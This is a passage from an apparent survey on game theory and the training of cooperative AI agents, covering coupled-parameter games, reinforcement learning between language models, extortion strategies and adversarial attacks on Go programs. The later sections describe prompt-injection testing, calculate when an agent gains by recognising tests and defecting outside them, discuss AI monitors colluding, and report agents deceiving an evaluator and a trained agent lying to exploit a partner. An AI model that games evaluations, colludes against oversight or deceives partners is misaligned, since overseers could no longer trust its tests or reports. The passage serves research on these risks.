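Milionis and colleagues also proved a version of the result that doesn't need exact ties. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, there are games, including small variations on their main example, where no such rule converges even to profiles from which no player can gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy alone. Neither result covers rules that use randomness or remember earlier play, and some random rules reach approximate equilibria. Practical training uses randomness, so these theorems don't rule out its success, but developers can't assume it will find an equilibrium.

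### Agents that respond to each other's parameters

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters instead of choosing from a list of strategies. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models agents whose behavior depends on both sides' parameters. Each agent has one parameter, θ, which ranges from −5 to 5 in the main experiments. Its probability of cooperating is σ(own θ + *g* × other's θ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling *g* measures how strongly an agent responds to the other's parameter.

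Each player then raises or lowers its own θ in whichever direction increases its own payoff, a method called gradient ascent. With the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If the two players cooperate with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first player expects 3*p*₂ − *p*₁. We can now calculate what happens when that player raises θ₁ slightly:

1. Its own probability of cooperating rises at the rate *p*₁(1 − *p*₁), which lowers its payoff.
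2. The other player's probability rises at the rate *g* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), which raises the first player's payoff three times as fast.
3. The first player's payoff therefore changes at the rate 3*g* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).
4. At the midpoint, both parameters are 0 and both probabilities are 1/2, so the rate is (3*g* − 1)/4.

Selfish training moves toward cooperation only if *g* is greater than 1/3. Without coupling, *g* is 0, so training always moves toward defection. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S). Todorov and colleagues confirmed this formula in simulations of four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the threshold is 3/7.

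Training can also reach cooperation that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and both agents start at the midpoint. Their parameters rise to 5, and each agent cooperates almost all the time and earns 2.00. But if one of them switched from 5 to −4.7, it would cooperate only 10% of the time while the other still cooperated 93% of the time, and it would earn 2.70. Gradient ascent doesn't find this switch because lowering the parameter slightly from 5 lowers the payoff, but a larger update could find it. With parameters limited to 5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if *g* is at least about 0.84. Todorov and colleagues found a similar result with their payoffs at *g* = 0.7, where a player could gain about 1 by deviating.

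In a further experiment, neural networks also learned how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response to either parameter often failed to. This is probably because each agent benefits when the other is responsive, but its training can change only its own responsiveness. A network's ability to cooperate is therefore not evidence that selfish training will lead it to cooperate.

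The model assumes that each agent has full access to the other's parameters. Language models usually have access only to each other's messages and past actions, so they have to learn reciprocity from those.

### Reinforcement learning between language models

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its own payoff and treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families this way in three games. Every model became greedy, including those that cooperated at first in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

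The models played against copies of themselves, so each update changed both players, and a move toward mutual cooperation would have raised both payoffs. The training method did not account for this because it credited each action only with the payoff of the agent that took it. Rewarding agents for the sum of both payoffs solved the problem but left them open to exploitation.

A third method, Advantage Alignment, trains agents to reciprocate. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to agent 1's own advantage, *A*₁. The new method replaces *A*₁ with:

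*A*₁ + βγ × *A*₂ × (discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages)

Here *A*₂ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ discounts more distant rounds. Training reinforces actions that help the other agent if agent 1 has recently done well, and actions that hurt the other agent if agent 1 has done badly.

Piche and colleagues compared the three methods in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand determines who values the coins more. The table shows average payoffs per round.

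| Training method | Against itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues then froze one agent and trained another to earn as much as possible against it. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand wins. When the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate. Reciprocity can therefore survive a partner's retraining. Llama 3.3 70B would probably fare badly in such a test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that it cooperates more after a partner defects than after a partner cooperates, so a partner trained against it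 would gain from defecting both in the current round and in the next.

Advantage Alignment isn't reliable yet. In 2 of 8 training runs, agents still became greedy. Three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3, with the same settings ended in malformed output. The method also requires access to the other agent's rewards during training, which competing companies may not share. Tewolde and colleagues raise the broader problem that fine-tuning for cooperation works only if users or model providers choose to do it.

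Reciprocity may also weaken during later training. Two agents that always cooperate with each other get little practice at retaliating. Training for some other purpose could then make them more lenient without changing how often they cooperate, much as drift can replace DupocBot with CooperateBot.

### What post-training does to cooperation

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on examples of good responses, and a further stage optimizes it for human preferences or other rewards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these stages in seven series of open models. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows average cooperation rates when the agents could see up to 40 past rounds.

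| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After the further stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Shared pot | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Threshold project | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Cooperation fell most in the donation game, where a player always earns more in a single round by giving nothing, and least in the threshold project, where a player earns more by joining if enough others join.

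Some of the base models' apparent cooperation may be indifference to payoffs. In the donation game, they cooperated about 54% of the time, close to a coin toss, whether a donation gave the other players 2.4 times what it cost the donor or only 1.1 times. In most of the games, post-trained models reduced their cooperation more sharply than base models did when its cost rose or its benefits shrank, so they seem to respond more to incentives.

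When the researchers raised the number of visible rounds from 2 to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the further stage of training, even though a longer history should make it easier to reward cooperation and punish defection. Most of the change in how models respond to history had therefore occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any optimization for rewards.

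### Training models to reason

In early 2025, models trained to reason at length often cooperated less than other models from the same developer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran 100 single-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with each model.

| Models compared | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
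| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

The models in a pair may differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Li and Shirado also found that when they prompted GPT-4o to work through a public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%, even though its weights hadn't changed. Some of the difference between the models may come from deliberating longer, not from the training. More recent models mostly defect in single-shot games with or without reasoning.

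Defection is the equilibrium of a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so these results don't show that reasoning models would fail to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round they could join a group whose members pay to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

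When the reasoning setting of a third model, o3-mini, was raised from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0. Agents would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. On the high setting, o3-mini used much more punishment relative to rewards, and each punishment token reduces its target's payoff by 3. Enforcement can therefore raise contributions and still leave agents worse off than they would be without cooperation.

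### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can change behavior in others. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the *Coopshift* researchers, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from a public goods game. The examples were selected for considering the long term, regardless of the action that followed, although 98% of them ended in cooperation. With 80 past rounds visible, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which were not in the training data. It reached nearly 100% in three of the four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

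This change was beneficial, but narrow training can also have equally broad effects that are harmful or unintended. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on narrow tasks changed behavior across unrelated areas. Developers can also choose the direction of the change. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning GPT-4o toward either self-interest or morality, using choices calculated from a single game. A developer who tests a model only on the fine-tuning task therefore doesn't know which other strategies have changed.

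### Where refinements misdescribe an update

Most refinements model disturbances as rare mistakes whose probability approaches zero. After a developer installs an update, the agent uses the new strategy every time, so the disturbance is neither rare nor small. The training stages in *Coopshift* reduced cooperation in the donation game from 54% to 10%. A test with a stated error rate, such as ε-robustness, is more useful for updates.

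An update also changes an agent's behavior in many situations at once, which can make cooperation much easier to exploit. Suppose Alice plays tit-for-tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma that continues with probability 0.99, but sometimes fails to retaliate. If each failure is an independent accident, Bob gains by defecting only when she fails more than 66% of the time.

Now suppose an update may have made Alice cooperate unconditionally. Bob can find out by defecting once and cooperating in the next round while he watches her response. If she retaliates, he returns to cooperation. If she doesn't, he defects for the rest of the game. The test earns him 1 immediately. It costs him 2.97 in expected payoff if she retaliates, and gains him about 98 more if she doesn't. If *m* is the probability that the update made her unconditionally cooperative, the test is worthwhile when:

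1 − 2.97(1 − *m*) + 98*m* > 0

This holds when *m* is above about 2%. The same average failure rate is therefore far more dangerous when one update causes all the failures than when they are independent. An analyst who estimated the rate from separate rounds and assumed independence would greatly overstate the arrangement's safety.

The third difference is that an update can reach every copy at once. If an update turns both players' DupocBots into DefectBots, each player's payoff drops from 2 to 0, and neither can gain by switching back alone. If an update moves every agent in the Stag Hunt from the joint venture to the safe option, any agent that returned to the venture alone would lose. Both original equilibria passed their tests, but those tests cover only changes by one player at a time.

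Releasing an update in stages makes the standard tests more relevant, because the updated agents are at first a small group of newcomers, which is the case that evolutionary stability covers. If fewer than a fifth of the agents in the Stag Hunt receive a faulty update, joining remains the best choice for the others, and the developer can withdraw the update. Developers can also use earlier versions of an agent as its training partners. When Piche and colleagues stopped doing so, cooperation collapsed in one of their games.

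A developer can still misjudge a staged release by comparing the wrong payoffs. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50% as GPT-4o cooperated less and less. Within the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, so it would have looked like the better model. But all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. Before extending a release, a developer therefore needs to compare groups that use only the new version with groups that use only the old one.

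## Adversaries, coalitions and unforeseen strategies

None of the tests so far fully covers an attacker, who can deviate every time, control several agents at once and use strategies missing from the model. For example, an attacker could write a program like DupocTrollBot, which removed mutual DupocBot's protection against errors.

Even ε-robustness, the test that comes closest, covers only strategies included in the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine-learning security, describes a long cycle in which researchers defended against each known attack and attackers then found a way around the defense.

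### Coalitions and arbitrary players

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a simple game that shows the danger of coalitions. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, each earns 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two earn 2 and the rest earn nothing. In all other cases, everyone earns nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can earn more by switching to 1 together.

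Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), combined protection against coalitions with protection against players whose goals nobody knows. An equilibrium is:

- *k-resilient* if no group of up to *k* players can make any of its members better off by deviating together
- *t-immune* if up to *t* players can do anything at all without leaving any of the others worse off
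- *(k,t)-robust* if it is *t*-immune and also stays *k*-resilient whatever up to *t* other players do

A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. The definition of resilience counts a group's deviation even if it helps only one member, because someone who has hijacked several machines needs only one of them to benefit.

Resilience doesn't imply immunity. In another of Halpern's examples, a group of agents is bargaining. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, but if one faulty agent leaves, everyone else gets nothing.

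A small public goods game shows how the two requirements conflict. Five AI agents maintain a shared service. In each round, an agent can contribute, which lowers its payoff by 1. If at least three contribute, the service works and adds 3 to every agent's payoff, so each agent gets 2 when all five contribute. Another round follows with probability δ. The table compares three rules that the agents might follow.

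| Rule | If a selfish agent stops contributing | If a faulty agent stops contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute until anyone fails to | It earns 3 once, then 0 | The others soon earn 0 |
| Contribute if at least four agents did so last time | It earns 3 in every round | The others still earn 2 |
| Always contribute, and shut out anyone who fails to | It earns 3 once, then 0 | The others still earn 2 |

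The strict rule in the top row is 2-resilient if δ is at least 1/3, but it isn't 1-immune. It also fails against coalitions of three, because they can run the service by themselves after the other two stop. One of them can skip the first contribution, earn 3, and then keep earning 2. The tolerant rule is 1-immune but isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

As long as the service is open to everyone, no rule that has all five agents contributing can be both 1-immune and 1-resilient. Suppose one agent never contributes. Immunity requires the other four to average at least 2 each, or 8 in total. When the service works, at least three of them have contributed, so their total is at most 12 − 3 = 9. The service must therefore work at least 8/9 of the time. The free rider then averages at least 2.67, which is more than the 2 it would earn by contributing.

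The third rule solves the problem by shutting out free riders. If δ is at least 1/3 and nobody can pass the service on to an excluded agent, the rule withstands any coalition together with up to two arbitrary agents. It fails against three because the remaining two agents can't keep the service running.

Permanent exclusion is dangerous when honest agents make mistakes. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, the service ends with the third exclusion, after about 78 rounds on average. A lighter penalty is to make an agent contribute for one round without access and then readmit it. A free rider then earns 3 in the first round and −1 in the next, instead of 2 in each, so the penalty still deters free riding if δ is at least 1/3.

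Someone also has to run the access list, and the agents may not trust any outsider to do it. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out when players can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages alone. The number of players needed depends on what else they have. The last column covers a coalition of size one plus one player who may behave arbitrarily.

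| What the players have | Players needed in general | With *k* = *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | More than 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment that hurts everyone | More than 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| A broadcast channel | More than 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys | More than *k* + *t* | 3 |

In the last two rows, a player may still be able to gain a little by deviating, but the designers can make that gain as small as they like.

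Many games have no robust equilibrium beyond the Nash case. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is never 1-immune, because if one player defects, the other gets at most 0 instead of 2. A player using DupocBot avoids dropping further to −1, but can't make an attacker cooperate.

### Coalitions that have to hold together

Independent agents may be unable to keep a coalition together. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed rejecting any equilibrium from which some group could deviate and make all its members better off. The single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no equilibrium that passes this test. Both players would gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation, but mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium because each player could then gain by defecting alone.

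Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston's *coalition-proof equilibrium* only has to withstand joint deviations that the deviating players would have no incentive to abandon. Mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because two players who agreed to cooperate would each gain by breaking the agreement.

Even this weaker requirement can be impossible to meet with three players. Suppose agents A, B and C each name a partner, and two of them work together only if they name each other. A prefers B, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Each agent gets 2 for working with its favorite, 1 for working with the other agent, and 0 for working alone.

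If A and B work together, B earns 1 and C earns 0. B and C would both gain by pairing up, and neither would want to leave, since B has its favorite and C would gain nothing by naming A while A is still naming B. By the same reasoning, every other pair breaks up too. The game also has an equilibrium in which each agent names its favorite with probability 2/3, but each agent then earns 2/3 on average, so any two would gain by pairing up for certain. The game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium, and its partnerships may never settle.

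Coalition-proofness suits agents that belong to different companies and can each abandon a joint plan. It gives no protection against someone who controls several agents, because those agents will carry out a joint plan even against their own interests, so resilience is the right test for that case.

### Extortion

An attacker can also exploit a partner that only pursues its own interests. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that enforce "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards", as quoted in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013).

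With the standard payoffs, suppose Alice cooperates with probability 0.6 after Bob cooperates and never cooperates after he defects. If Bob cooperates in a fraction *y* of the rounds, then over a long game Alice cooperates in 0.6*y* of them. Since cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, the average payoffs per round are:

- Alice: 3*y* − 0.6*y* = 2.4*y*
- Bob: 3 × 0.6*y* − *y* = 0.8*y*

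Alice earns three times as much as Bob whatever he does. Bob can change only the total they share, so his best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives him 0.8 and Alice 2.4. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that this best reply gives the extortioner, here Alice, more than mutual cooperation would.

With other payoffs, the extortioner may also need to consider its own last action. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Alice cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 if only she cooperated, 7/26 if only Bob did, and 0 after mutual defection. With this strategy, her gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times Bob's.

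*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also describes *equalizers*, strategies that fix the partner's payoff. With the standard payoffs, if Alice cooperates with probability 2/3 after Bob cooperates and 1/3 after he defects, Bob averages exactly 1 per round whatever he does.

Extortion isn't an equilibrium, because if Bob always cooperates, Alice could earn more by always defecting, which would give her 3 per round. Extortion works because Bob adapts his strategy and Alice doesn't. An AI system that keeps learning from its payoffs is therefore especially vulnerable to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, since it will learn to give in.

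Bob can instead refuse by playing tit-for-tat, in which case cooperation soon dies out and both players earn about 0. Bob then earns 0.8 less per round than if he had given in, and Alice earns 2.4 less. Young (2017) shows in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defense when the players take turns. Bob gains from refusing only if someone on Alice's side notices the loss and changes her strategy.

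Experiments with people have had conflicting results on whether extortion earns more than generosity. In an early experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that people in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn.

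In an evolving population, extortioners do badly because they earn nothing from one another. With Alice's strategy, they could invade a population that always cooperates, but their share would stop growing at one-third. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) finds that extortioners fail except in very small populations, and that selection replaces them with generous strategies. However, an attacker with outside funding can keep using a strategy that selection would remove.

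### Changes that the other player can't see

Conditional cooperation depends on noticing when a partner changes its behavior. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when players can't notice. They consider programs that choose an action after receiving some information about the opponent's program. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, any information it might receive and any action it might prefer, it could submit a substitute that:

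- looks the same to the opponent as the original program
- takes the preferred action when it receives that information

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomizes between programs are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game in which nobody randomizes. The main part of the proof is short:

1. Take an equilibrium between two programs, and let *x* be Alice's best action against what Bob's program does in it.
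2. Alice can replace her program with a substitute that takes action *x* and looks the same to Bob's program.
3. Bob's program receives the same information as before, so it takes the same action as before.
4. Alice's program was already a best reply, so the substitute can't earn her more. Her original action must therefore have been as good as *x*.
5. The same argument applies to Bob, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

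The converse holds because, like mutual defection, any such equilibrium of the original game survives when the players submit programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is left, even if just one player can deviate undetectably. If Alice can, she must defect in any equilibrium of this kind, and Bob then does better by submitting DefectBot than by cooperating.

The theorem applies directly to testing. If Bob sees only how Alice's agent behaves on a set of test inputs, she can change its behavior on every other input without his noticing. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can therefore deter bad behavior only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from real interactions.

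An agent may have to recognize tests very reliably to gain by defecting outside them. Suppose it must cooperate in 10 tests before it gets one real interaction, in which its partner cooperates. It earns 2 if it cooperates there, 3 if it defects, and 0 if it fails any test. The agent recognizes each test with probability *r* and defects whenever it sees no sign of a test. It passes all 10 with probability *r*¹⁰, so it expects to earn 3*r*¹⁰, which is more than 2 only if *r* is above about 96%. An agent that defects only occasionally when it sees no sign of a test can gain once *r* is above 95%.

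This calculation assumes that the agent recognizes each test independently. If all 10 tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, an agent that knows the feature will pass every one. Defecting then benefits the agent if its chance of knowing the feature is above two-thirds, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Testers would gain more from varying the tests or drawing them from real interactions.

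### Attacks on strong Go programs

Even an agent with no hidden intentions may behave badly in situations that its developers never tested. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

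Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. The program doesn't play Go well, but it steers KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. The attack also works on other strong programs, and human experts can carry it out unaided.

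An equilibrium strategy for Go would win at least half its games against any opponent if the players took each color equally often. KataGo's play must therefore be very far from equilibrium in some positions, though this doesn't show in its ordinary games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the other two, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense, and built a Go program with a different type of neural network. The defended versions of KataGo learned to beat the old attackers, but new attackers beat all three programs. The table shows results for the first two defenses, including one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. KataGo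 is superhuman when its search makes 64 visits to possible positions per move.

| Defended program | Attack | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offered stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
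| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker from training | 65,536 | 42% |

In the attack with offered stones, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Training the attackers took little computing power. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into the defended program. Searching more made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable.

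The weakness seems to have persisted. In August 2026, the former champion Ke Jie said people could beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never explore certain positions. Agents trained to cooperate with copies of themselves could have similar gaps. For example, an attacker might find an unusual sequence of messages after which an agent fails to retaliate. Go has only winners and losers, so these experiments can't show how common such gaps are in cooperative agents. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because defense should be easy in a game with few legal moves and a program that already plays far better than people.

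Language-model agents face the same kind of attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defenses against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It keeps rewriting the hidden instructions to get past the developer's defense. The defenses that held up best restricted where the agent could get the inputs for its tools, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. A cooperative agent could have similar limits, such as a cap on how much it can lose to one partner, which would hold even against unforeseen strategies.

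### When people want the cooperation to fail

When AI agents are supposed to check one another, cooperation between them can mean collusion. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting.

The theorem on undetectable deviations suggests a remedy, which is to let each agent report the other without the other finding out. Neither can then make its silence depend on the other's. In a single interaction, the only equilibrium without randomization is for both to report. But the secrecy has to last, because agents that meet again could punish a report they learn about later.

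This remedy also assumes that each agent acts in its own interest. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Agents that make such sacrifices might stay silent even when reporting would be safe and profitable.
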